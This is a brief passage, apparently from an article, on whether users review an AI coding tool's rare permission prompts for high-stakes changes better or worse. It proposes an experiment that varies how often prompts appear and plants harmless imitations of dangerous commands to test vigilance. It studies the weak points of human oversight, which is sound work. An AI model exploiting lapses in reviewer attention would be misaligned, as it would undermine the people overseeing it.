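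Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to the systems their customers depend on. If the tool interrupted them only a few times a week, they might review these changes better, because each prompt would signal something unusual. But they might also do worse, because they were out of practice or assumed that the AI check had already caught anything serious. The company's test can't settle this, because its testers saw prompts throughout the session. A company could find out by randomly varying how often its users see a prompt and, weeks after they started using the tool, planting a harmless imitation of a dangerous command among the real ones.
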